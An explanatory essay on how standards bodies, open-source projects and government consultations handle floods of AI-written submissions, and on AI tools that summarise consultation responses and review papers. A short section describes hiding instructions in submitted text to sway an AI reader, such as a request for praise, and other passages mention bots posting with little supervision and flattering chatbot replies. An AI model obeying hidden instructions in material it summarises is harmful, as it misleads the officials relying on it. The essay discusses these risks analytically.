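Suppose the group with 40 reading hours, 60 genuine submissions and 200 poor ones opens a second queue for AI-assisted work. AI helped write 20 of the genuine submissions and all the poor ones. The group finishes the main queue first and spends any remaining time on the second, in order of arrival.

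| Arrangement | Genuine work without AI that gets read (of 40) | Genuine work with AI that gets read (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One queue, in order of arrival | 25 | 13 |
| Two queues, everyone honest | 40 | 9 |
| Two queues, half the poor items sent to the main one | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Two queues, nobody reads the second | 40 | 0 |

If senders choose their queue honestly, the group reads 49 genuine submissions instead of 38. People who work without AI get all the benefit, while careful AI users do worse than before. If half the poor items go into the main queue, clearing them leaves three hours and twenty minutes for the other queue. Honest AI users then have a strong reason to use the main queue too, which would make the separation useless.

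The last row shows how easily a separate channel can go unread. People in the main queue would notice nothing wrong, and the group would have 20 spare hours a week. To prevent this, a forum can reserve a fixed number of hours for the second queue and publish how many of its submissions get a human reply. It could also move a few of these submissions into the main queue each month without a label. If readers there accepted a much higher share than readers of the second queue did, submissions in the second queue would not be getting a fair hearing.

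How much a forum must do with automated contributions depends on its obligations. A software project can refuse unsolicited AI work and tell people so, which is kinder than letting them submit to a queue nobody reads. A federal agency can't refuse automated comments this way, because it must answer significant points even in comments it stores separately.

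## Mailing lists and standards bodies

A standards body can't easily put AI-assisted messages in a separate queue, because people who disagree have to answer each other in the same place. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sends every message on a working group's mailing list to all its subscribers. In 2026, participants began to argue about how to handle messages written by a model.

### Objections instead of headcounts

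The IETF decides by rough consensus. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains that a group reaches it by addressing every objection, though it need not accommodate them all. The chairs judge when this has happened. They may poll a meeting to gauge opinion, but the poll doesn't decide the matter. In Resnick's view, a group can have rough consensus with five people in favour and 100 against, if the 100 raise no objection that the group hasn't already addressed.

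Suppose 95 engineers support a design and one points out that an attacker could use it to exhaust a server's memory. If nobody can answer her objection, the chairs should not declare consensus. If the group shows that a size limit would prevent the attack, the chairs can declare consensus even though she still dislikes the design. A thousand more messages of support would not change either outcome, so a campaign like the 20,000 emails in Southern California should have little direct effect on a well-run working group.

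It is much easier to flood the discussion. The chairs can't know that a message raises nothing new until somebody has read it, and on a mailing list many people read the same message:

reading time used = messages × minutes to read one × people who read it.

If 150 people follow a list and a long message takes four minutes to read, that message takes up ten hours of their time in total. Twenty such messages a week would take each reader 80 minutes, before anyone wrote a reply. Experts can skip messages that look worthless, but the chairs still need to know whether any of those messages contained an unanswered objection. Someone using a chatbot can also produce a new objection each time the group answers the last one. The rule that protects the lone engineer therefore also lets one careless person take up a lot of other people's time.

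In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a talk at the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, Nottingham warned that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups and that some bots appeared to be taking part with little or no supervision. He suggested that the IETF's openness might have become a vulnerability now that a draft takes so little effort to write. His slides give no counts to show how large the flood is.

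### Eighty messages about slop

On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard wrote to the IETF's general discussion list under the heading *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. His message, quoted in a reply by Moriarty (2026), said that a couple of working groups had received badly thought-out emails that looked pasted from a chatbot, with peculiarly polite follow-ups that either acknowledged the mistakes or denied that there were any. Hilliard suspected that people were giving the groups' messages to a model and pasting back its answers.

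He did not object to people using AI to overcome the language barrier, but he feared that specialists who had to review these messages and answer them by hand would burn out. He asked whether the IETF had any guidelines. The thread grew to more than 80 messages, which would take nearly three hours to read at two minutes each.

Several people wanted authors to disclose AI use. Bob Hinden favoured requiring this for Internet-Drafts, the working documents that can become RFCs, but probably not for emails. Carpenter (2026) proposed two yes-or-no questions for anyone submitting a draft: whether the authors had used AI, and if so, whether they had personally verified the material. Cheng Li supported disclosure and disliked reading AI-generated documents, especially ones that no human had checked.

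Others doubted that declarations of AI use would work. John Levine expected the people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rules or because their employer paid a bonus for publishing an RFC. Christian Hopps, quoted in Wilton (2026), thought people wanted the declarations so that they could ignore drafts nobody had checked, but he argued that someone willing to post such a draft was unlikely to admit it. He added that the developers of the routing software FRR had decided not to consider AI use because they already review every code change and accept or reject it on quality. George Michaelson asked what should happen if the IETF discovered a false declaration just before publication. He wrote that any specific penalty would need careful definition and would probably lead to appeals.

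Carpenter's second question would be easier to enforce than his first, because an invented reference would show that the authors hadn't checked the draft properly. But six days later he described only the first question, saying that the IETF couldn't reasonably ask for details. He suggested that email senders add a line such as "AI contributed to this text" and let readers decide what to do.

Michael Richardson thought the IETF would take the least risk by declining AI help altogether, because a model's output might infringe the copyright in its training material. Carpenter couldn't see how the IETF would decline all AI help. Huitema (2026) questioned what "AI-generated" meant, since an author might refine a prompt many times, ask a model to improve a finished draft, work with the model paragraph by paragraph, or accept its suggestions for ending a sentence. He wanted the IETF to address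 copyright and plagiarism directly.

A third option was to treat these messages like any other disruption. On the first day of the thread, Levine (2026) wrote that the two were basically the same problem, because both got in the way of the group's work. He suspected many senders thought they were doing nothing wrong, but didn't consider that an excuse.

Rob Wilton was less worried. He had recently submitted a set of guidelines written mostly by AI, after reviewing the text himself, and had told his reviewers how he produced it. He expected respected participants who sent rubbish to quickly lose their peers' respect. Job Snijders asked what would follow from that, and saw "zero consequences" for the sender. Reputation probably restrains someone like Wilton, whose colleagues know him, but newcomers have much less to lose.

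### A reader and a writer compare notes

*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) describes one such dispute that ended more constructively. Chong Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, had explained on an IETF list that AI helped express ideas Feng had developed independently. Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, had identified Feng's text as LLM-generated and stopped engaging. The two then decided to write a document together about LLM use in email, slides, chat and other discussion, but not in the text of drafts and RFCs.

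In his part, Farrell says such messages are often long, hard to follow and excessively positive about the message they answer. He is more troubled that people who use AI seem not to ask others what they meant, perhaps because the model picks an interpretation and treats it as settled. He argues that a reader who can't tell whether the named person is really taking part has little choice but to treat the messages as spam. But he recognises that ignoring them won't work if AI use becomes common, and that AI translation could let many more capable engineers participate.

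Feng uses an AI assistant to find relevant threads, then reads the original messages and forms a position. The assistant may argue the other side to test that position. It then drafts a reply in English, and Feng corrects the draft, sometimes over several rounds, until it matches what Feng meant. The assistant tends to hedge where Feng wants to commit to a view. Feng approves every message before it is sent and takes responsibility for it. This removes much of the work of writing in a second language and makes it easier to follow several groups, but the repeated checking still limits how much one person can send.

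From this experience, Farrell and Feng propose four norms, which they call extremely tentative:

- Form your own position before using AI.
- Check that the AI's text still expresses that position, as well as checking that it is correct.
- Be open about how you used AI.
- If you suspect that someone is using AI, you may ask about it on the list, provided you don't make it an accusation.

The authors are more confident that the IETF needs some guidelines. Feng justifies the first norm partly by claiming that AI can't originate ideas, which is already hard to defend. A better justification is that the group needs someone who understands the position well enough to defend it or change it when others reply. But readers can't check whether a sender followed the first two norms, so these mainly help people who already want to use AI responsibly. The authors still disagree about whether it would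 be good if readers could no longer notice AI help at all.

Their August version also records other participants' comments. Some thought that a ban would fail, that newcomers wouldn't know the rules, or that AI disclosures would become as common and useless as website cookie notices. Others valued hearing a familiar person's own voice, which helps them judge what that person writes. One suggested publishing guidance for people to give their AI agents, such as to put the main point first and double-check claims. Nottingham has already released similar instructions, which tell an agent to leave sending to a human, use real sources and respect questions the group has settled. These instructions can help only if people choose to install them.

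The document is an individual draft, so it has no formal standing in the IETF. It expires on 7 February 2027 unless updated or replaced, and Farrell doesn't expect it to become an RFC. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, compares such drafts to white papers, which raise ideas without committing anyone to them. The post also describes a shift in opinion over about two years, from a strong presumption against AI in these discussions to suggestions that careful use may be beneficial overall.

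### Moderation by conduct

The IETF had already been revising its rules for people who disrupt discussions. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the standards process, approved the revision on 10 February, three days after Hilliard's complaint (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2026). *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026) sets out the new policy, which doesn't mention AI. It regulates what people do in a discussion, so a moderator can apply it without knowing how they wrote their messages.

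Under the old rules, chairs could act only on their own lists, through a procedure that Eggert and Lear call slow and cumbersome. The procedure was based on the assumption that a disruptive person was merely misguided and would change after a conversation. Removing someone from several lists required a separate, rarely used process that involved the whole community.

The new policy still gives chairs the main responsibility for their groups' lists, chats and code repositories. The steering group will appoint at least five moderators to support them. The moderators can step in when a chair doesn't respond or when someone disrupts several groups at once, and they also run the general discussion list. Chairs and moderators can slow a person's posts automatically, approve messages before they go out, issue a warning, or suspend the person for a fixed or indefinite period. They can't use this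 policy to delete messages or keep anyone out of meetings.

These measures can be taken against disruptive behaviour, which the policy doesn't define but illustrates with examples. They include going off topic, rudeness, repeatedly arguing against a group's approved charter, and "sealioning", which means endlessly asking for evidence while remaining superficially polite. Unsolicited bulk messages also count as disruptive. Holding a minority view or disagreeing in a respectful and relevant way does not.

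A person who faces a restriction must be told immediately. If a suspension lasts more than 14 days, the affected group must be told too. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can take it first to the area director (the steering group member responsible for that field), then to the full steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Members of the steering group and the board can't serve as moderators, since they may have to hear an appeal. A person suspended indefinitely can ask to return after one year, and once a year after that. They can't appeal a refusal, because repeated appeals could themselves overwhelm the IETF.

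The moderators must first write detailed procedures, with input from the community, and the steering group must approve them. Until then, the old rules remain in force.

### Conduct or authorship

The table compares this approach with a rule that bans AI-written messages.

| Case | Rule on conduct | Rule against AI-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts 15 long AI-written replies a day and ignores the answers | Chairs can act on the pattern | Chairs must first establish AI use |
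| Someone does the same by hand | Chairs can act on the pattern | The rule doesn't apply |
| A second-language engineer sends one sound objection that AI helped her write | Chairs have no reason to act | She breaks the rule |
| Forty newcomers each send one poor AI-written message | Chairs have 40 separate cases and little pattern to act on | Chairs must establish AI use 40 times |

The main advantage of moderating conduct is that nobody has to prove AI use. A chair can point to the messages in the public archive, and the sender can dispute whether they were disruptive. To enforce a rule on authorship, the chair would have to rely on a detector, which can wrongly flag human writing, or on readers' impressions. Moses Ma, whom Karp (2026) quotes on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, reported from a small experiment that about a quarter of the forum's participants couldn't reliably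 distinguish AI text from human writing. Ma gave few details, so the figure is only rough, but he also concluded that the real problem was people using long messages as a strategy.

The work this approach requires grows with the number of people it restricts. Suppose a chair needs three hours to review someone's messages, write to them and deal with the reply. That is worthwhile if it stops a person who has sent 40 poor messages and would have sent 40 more. If 40 people have each sent one poor message, dealing with all of them would take 120 hours and might prevent very few further messages, since many of them would never have written again. Chairs are volunteers with technical work of their own, so they would probably ignore most of these cases.

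A chair usually acts only after everyone has received the messages. In the example with 150 readers, a chair who reviewed messages before they went out would spend four minutes on a poor one and save the others almost ten hours. Reviewing every message would delay the whole discussion and give the chair a lot of power over it, but a group could require review only for first-time posters. Honest newcomers would then have to wait, and a chair who misunderstood an unfamiliar objection might keep the group from ever seeing it.

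Judgments about conduct can also be unfair. The lone engineer who keeps writing that nobody has answered her question about memory may look like a sealion to people who want to finish the standard. The policy protects dissent, but she might have to appeal to get that protection. A chair could reduce the risk by checking whether anyone had answered her before deciding she was disruptive.

Some cases don't fit the policy's examples easily. Nottingham asks whether it is disruptive to let an LLM argue a point on a list unsupervised, and whether it is harassment to announce that you think another participant is a bot and are ignoring them. Farrell and Feng would allow a polite question about AI use, but a person who writes awkward English might have to answer it repeatedly.

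### Advice from a W3C board

The W3C, which develops standards for the web, has had similar complaints. On 13 February 2026, six days after Hilliard's message, Kolarik (2026) wrote to a W3C mailing list on digital credentials that the list felt flooded with LLM-generated replies. He used LLMs to proofread his own writing but objected to people letting a model write the whole response.

The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) followed in March. The board treats using an LLM as a personal choice and holds people responsible for whatever they produce with one. It sees benefits in using LLMs to write tests, build demonstrations, suggest names and edit text, particularly in an international community. The risks it lists include subtle errors, leaks of members' confidential information, and "second-hand burdening", its term for the load that long automated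 arguments place on other people. It suggests guardrails but imposes no penalties.

In *LLMs in the standards process*, Hidde de Vries explains that he, a sceptic, wrote the text with an enthusiast, and that it covers what the board mostly agrees on. The board endorsed it, but the W3C as a whole and its member organisations did not. It may help considerate participants decide when to use AI, but chairs will need other rules to stop someone from flooding a list.

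## Using AI to read and summarise submissions

Moderation, caps and identity checks reduce the number of submissions that reach readers. They help little when most submissions are sound, or when a public body has to consider everything it receives. In those cases, a forum can instead use AI to help its readers get through more submissions.

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. A 2025 call for evidence on the water industry in England and Wales drew over 50,000 responses in eight weeks, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person more than two working years. Departments often pay consultants to do this work, at a price of up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult* page. The Incubator,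 a government team that builds AI tools, is testing its own tool, also called Consult, on a few live consultations, and a wider launch is planned for 2027.

### From comments to a list of themes

The Department for Transport has built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes most of the steps that such systems share:

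1. Software groups copies of the same letter, so that staff read the shared text once.
2. A model extracts the claims in each response. One person may object to the cost, ask for an exemption and report a fact about her own house.
3. The system groups the claims into themes. The department runs a model several times on the same responses, shuffled into a different order each time, and a further step merges the overlapping themes.
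4. Officials read a random sample of responses and then rename, merge, drop or add themes.
5. Several models vote on which themes each response mentions, and a theme counts if a majority agree.
6. Staff may check a sample of these assignments. The system reports how often each theme appears, and officials choose quotations and write the government's reply.

Designs differ on the second step. The department tried splitting each response into separate points first, but found that giving models whole responses worked as well or better. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that extracts structured evidence from the 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on online consumer protection.

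### How a decisive comment gets lost

Suppose 5,000 people respond to a proposal to phase out gas water heaters. One of them, an electrician, explains that flats with a certain type of wiring can't take an electric heater until the grid company upgrades the building, which takes a year. That makes the agency's timetable impossible for those flats, and nobody else mentions the problem.

A model might classify this as "installation costs", which is related but omits the year's delay. If the model records the delay separately, the merging step may merge it into a broader theme, or an official may drop a theme that only one person raised. A random sample of 120 responses has a 2.4% chance of including the electrician's. Even if the point is kept, it will be at the bottom of a table that ranks themes by how many people mentioned them.

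The Scottish Government used the AI tool Consult to analyse responses about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six officials checked the themes Consult had assigned. The officials used the label "Other", for a relevant point that no theme covered, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added the label, Consult had marked the response as giving no reason.

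Officials also used the label for general negativity or when they overlooked an existing theme, so some of the 793 responses were not lost arguments. But when officials went back to these responses, they often found the missing point in a longer list of themes that Consult had generated. Those points were dropped when Consult condensed the list, even though officials had reviewed both versions and signed off the final one.

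### How closely Consult agrees with people

The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of a person's themes that the tool found (recall) with the share of the tool's themes that the person accepted (precision):

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision).

If a person assigns themes A and C to a response and the tool assigns only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and the score is 0.67. The table gives the average scores from the two UK tools.

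| Test | Did people see the tool's answer first? | Tool and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier consultation |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Not measured this way |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | 0.75 | Not measured this way |

The benefits test was the largest, with 125 people checking 87,738 responses to 17 questions, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). When only one person checked a response, they left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time. When two people checked the same response, they chose identical themes 65% of the time. The team concluded that Consult's themes matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' themes matched each other.

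That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. If two editors independently correct the same draft and each changes 27% of the sentences, each version will match the draft in 73% of sentences, but only about 53% will be unchanged in both. The editors will agree with the draft more than with each other, whatever its quality. Experts also gave feedback on the themes between the two stages, so the 73% and the 65% don't come from quite the same task.

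The same evaluation included responses from a campaign website. When two people checked each response, Consult scored about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, while the two people scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next stage, with one person checking, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI found this encouraging, but such a large rise also suggests that the score depends heavily on who checks the responses and which list of themes they use.

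The Department for Transport avoided the problem in its blind test, where people analysed 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's work. The tool scored 0.75, well below the 0.93 from live consultations. The two tests used different data, so people's tendency to accept an answer already on the screen may explain only part of the gap. In the blind test, the tool also found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75%, but about half the themes it proposed matched none of theirs. Those could be real points that people missed, trivial ones or inventions, and the results don't show which.

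The tool compared well with crowdworkers but less well with the department's own researchers. On eight questions that crowdworkers had coded, agreement between the tool and the crowdworkers was slightly higher than agreement among the crowdworkers. On one question that two of the researchers had coded separately, agreement between the researchers was 0.77, on a scale that corrects for chance, while agreement between the tool and the human coding was 0.60.

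### Common themes and rare ones

Both teams argue that small disagreements matter little if the ranking of themes stays the same. In the benefits consultation, themes moved half a place in the ranking on average when reviewers corrected Consult's work. But this calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so it provides no evidence about rare arguments.

Reviewers in that test marked 4.5% of responses as making a substantive point that no theme covered. The team is reassured by this that the list had no common gaps, and is probably right. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and the electrician's would be among them. Consult could not choose this label itself, so only the human check distinguished those responses from the rest.

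The transport tool makes a separate list of what the department calls "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. In live consultations, it found 90% of the 749 insights on the final lists. But officials made those lists by adding to the tool's own after reading only a sample of the responses, so they had little chance of finding a rare point that the tool had missed. In a consultation on driving tests with about 25,600 responses per question, the tool found 100% of the insights on the final list, which means that officials added almost nothing.

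A department could test whether AI summaries keep unusual but important comments by writing 20 of them, hiding them among the real ones and counting how many reach the final summary. It would have to vary how clearly the comments were written, since the people with the most useful facts are not always the best at explaining them.

There is some reassuring evidence on whether these tools overlook particular groups. Consult was almost equally accurate for people with and without a disability. The transport tool was not meaningfully less accurate for people whose main language wasn't English, but those respondents came from an online research panel and probably wrote better English than many members of the public.

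### Four models and one docket

A summary also depends on which model produces it. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about the foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 91% to 96% accuracy. When they created their own themes, all four agreed on the theme of only 18 comments (1.4%), even after the researchers grouped similar labels. With a list of 17 categories from nutrition experts, all four agreed on 377 (29.9%).

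Some of these disagreements are minor. A convenience store worker wrote that minimum stock levels would leave fresh food to spoil. One model labelled the comment "small store burden", another "inventory waste", and two chose "small business impact". All are reasonable, but an official would learn that the rule might waste food only from "inventory waste". The experts' list made the labels more uniform but not reliable, since the models matched the researchers' choice of theme for only 41% to 70% of comments. An agency that tested the models only on telling support from opposition would have approved all four, even though each would have summarised the docket differently.

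### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial of AI in peer review took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. The system produced them all in less than a day for under $1 per paper, using computing that OpenAI donated.

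The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

To test the system, the researchers had a model insert 783 errors into copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single instruction to review the paper. It was best at catching errors of correctness (76%) and worst at catching errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage that assessed significance had caught 53% of these, so some errors the system found were left out of the final review. Consult's missing themes were lost in the same way, when a longer analysis was shortened. The test didn't count false criticisms or include human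 reviewers, so it can't show whether the system is better than people.

The comparison with people comes from a survey with 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, fewer than one for every 11 papers. People with strong opinions may also have been the most likely to respond.

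These are participants' opinions. Biswas and colleagues did not measure whether the conference accepted better papers. The trial replaced no reviewers, so it saved them no work, and it probably added some, because participants often complained that the AI reviews were too long.

### Sorting bug reports and code

Software projects can use AI to look for duplicate reports, run the steps that are supposed to trigger a fault, and suggest which reports are urgent. They have an advantage over government departments because a maintainer can often check the result by running the program.

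Judging importance is harder. Most of the findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl were real faults, but the team accepted few of them as vulnerabilities. That tested finding faults, and sorting other people's reports may be easier. But respondents at AAAI-26 also complained that the AI reviews were weak on a paper's novelty and significance. It is probably safer to let a model point out likely duplicates, which a maintainer can compare in a minute, than let it decide which reports go to the bottom of the queue.

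A project could measure the risk by running such a tool in the background for a month while maintainers sort reports as usual, then counting the confirmed faults that the tool would have put last. It should also track the number of submissions, since pull requests rose sharply at first in projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Additional submissions may take up some of the capacity the tool frees.

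### Better heard than unread

The best argument for these tools is that the alternative is often worse. Government analysts do not always read every response to a very large consultation. If staff can read only 500 of 20,000 comments, there is a 2.5% chance that anyone reads the electrician's. A model that reads all 20,000 and picks out unusual points for a person to look at would be a big improvement, even if it missed half of those points. Human analysts also get tired and have expectations about what people will say. Officials in the Scottish trial thought Consult's themes were less biased than their own would have been, because Consult drew them only from the responses.

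Unread comments can contain a lot of information. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to US federal rules and finds that commenters bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt a commenter's wording in 11% to 26% of cases.

The tools also save time, though nobody has measured exactly how much. In the benefits consultation, people took a median of 19 seconds to check each response, but the evaluation had no comparison group working without Consult. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, based on rough costs and a comparison with staff analysing every response by hand. The saving is smaller where staff would have read only a sample, but more people's responses get at least some consideration.

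Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that most members of the public it asked about Consult were comfortable with it because it handles a small part of the process, people oversee it and it makes no decisions. They also suggested using AI to translate responses and to interpret handwritten and spoken ones, which would help people who cannot use an online form.

The argument is much weaker for a docket with 200 comments, because staff could read them properly in a day or two and a summary would replace that reading.

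### Writing for the machine

People who know that a model will read their submission can write it to influence the model. The crudest method is to hide instructions in the text. ICML did this to catch reviewers who used LLMs, and an author could just as easily hide a request for praise. The Department for Transport lists malicious responses among the risks it is still testing for.

Other methods break no rules. If a system ranks themes by how many responses mention them, a campaign can ask each supporter to make the same five points in different words. Respondents at AAAI-26 worried that authors would write papers to please AI reviewers at the expense of the science. These fears are reasonable but so far untested, since the trial did not look for such behaviour.

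Readers may also defer to the AI. At AAAI-26, only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. That suggests little deference, although people may not notice when they are influenced. These respondents had also read the paper itself, or were supposed to have, whereas an official who has seen only a summary of 20,000 comments has nothing to compare it with. After the Scottish trial, officials said they should have trusted the AI's original themes more and changed them less. They may have been right, since the longer list contained many of the missing points, but an official who had grown used to accepting the tool's output might say the same.

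It would help staff to know which of a tool's answers are likely to be wrong. The Department for Transport tried to use the model's probabilities for this, but the model gave every assignment a probability close to 100%, including the wrong ones.

The most serious objection concerns agencies that have a legal duty to consider comments. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that the US government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. One of her reasons is that AI only predicts which words go together, but an agency can still measure how accurately a tool sorts comments. It is harder to answer the critics she cites, who warn that if AI both reads comments and drafts the replies, the agency's engagement with them could be "quite superficial". She also points to a lawsuit in which a student advocacy group alleges that the US Department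 of Education appears to have used AI this way.

This objection would stand even if the AI made no mistakes, because the agency could answer every point in the docket without anyone who has the power to change the rule thinking about any of them. It is much weaker when a model finds the electrician's comment and an official then has to decide what to do about the wiring.

Summaries written by a model may also favour some commenters' arguments over others. When *DOCKET* asked models how proposed rules should change, they mostly made the same claims as government and industry commenters, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Telling the model to adopt a persona didn't help. A model that summarises comments may not share this tendency, because it works from the comments themselves, but an agency should check whether the points the summaries omit come mostly from one kind of commenter.

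### Keeping the judgment with people

One way to reduce these risks is to link each theme to the responses behind it. Consult's dashboard lets officials read the originals, and the transport tool shows how it merged earlier themes into each final one. Staff can use these links to catch a summary that misrepresents a comment, but not to find a comment that the summary left out. To find omissions, staff have to read a random sample of responses in full and check whether each point appears in the summary.

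The transport department has a calculator for working out how many responses to read. With 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, it gives a sample size of 120 for 95% confidence of seeing every theme. A sample that size would still usually miss a point that only a few people made.

Staff therefore need a second pile, made up of unusual responses. It could contain every response that fits no theme, if the tool has a label for these and applies it readily. Najera and colleagues suggest sending people the comments on which models disagree. In their docket, even with the experts' list, that would mean reading 883 of the 1,260 comments. Staff could reduce this to 266 by reading only those where the models chose three or more themes or disagreed about whether the writer supported the rule. Four models can also agree and all miss the same point, so staff would still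 need the random sample.

In a smaller part of the same study, one annotator labelled 40 comments before seeing any model's answer, then looked at the models' labels and could revise their own. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed an idea that no model had proposed. This is slight evidence because it comes from one person, but it suggests that a model's reading can prompt people to think again if they see it after forming their own view.

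Leaving scores out of AI reviews, as AAAI-26 did, has a similar purpose. A busy committee can sort 20,000 papers by score without reading the reasons, but it has to read and weigh a list of weaknesses to use it. A harshly worded review can still convey a verdict, so requiring reviewers to submit their own reports before seeing the AI's would protect them better.

Agencies could also let commenters check which themes the system had attached to their responses. The electrician would see "installation costs" and could write back to say that this left out the point about the wiring. These checks would take up some of the time the tool had saved, and they would mostly help people patient enough to do them.
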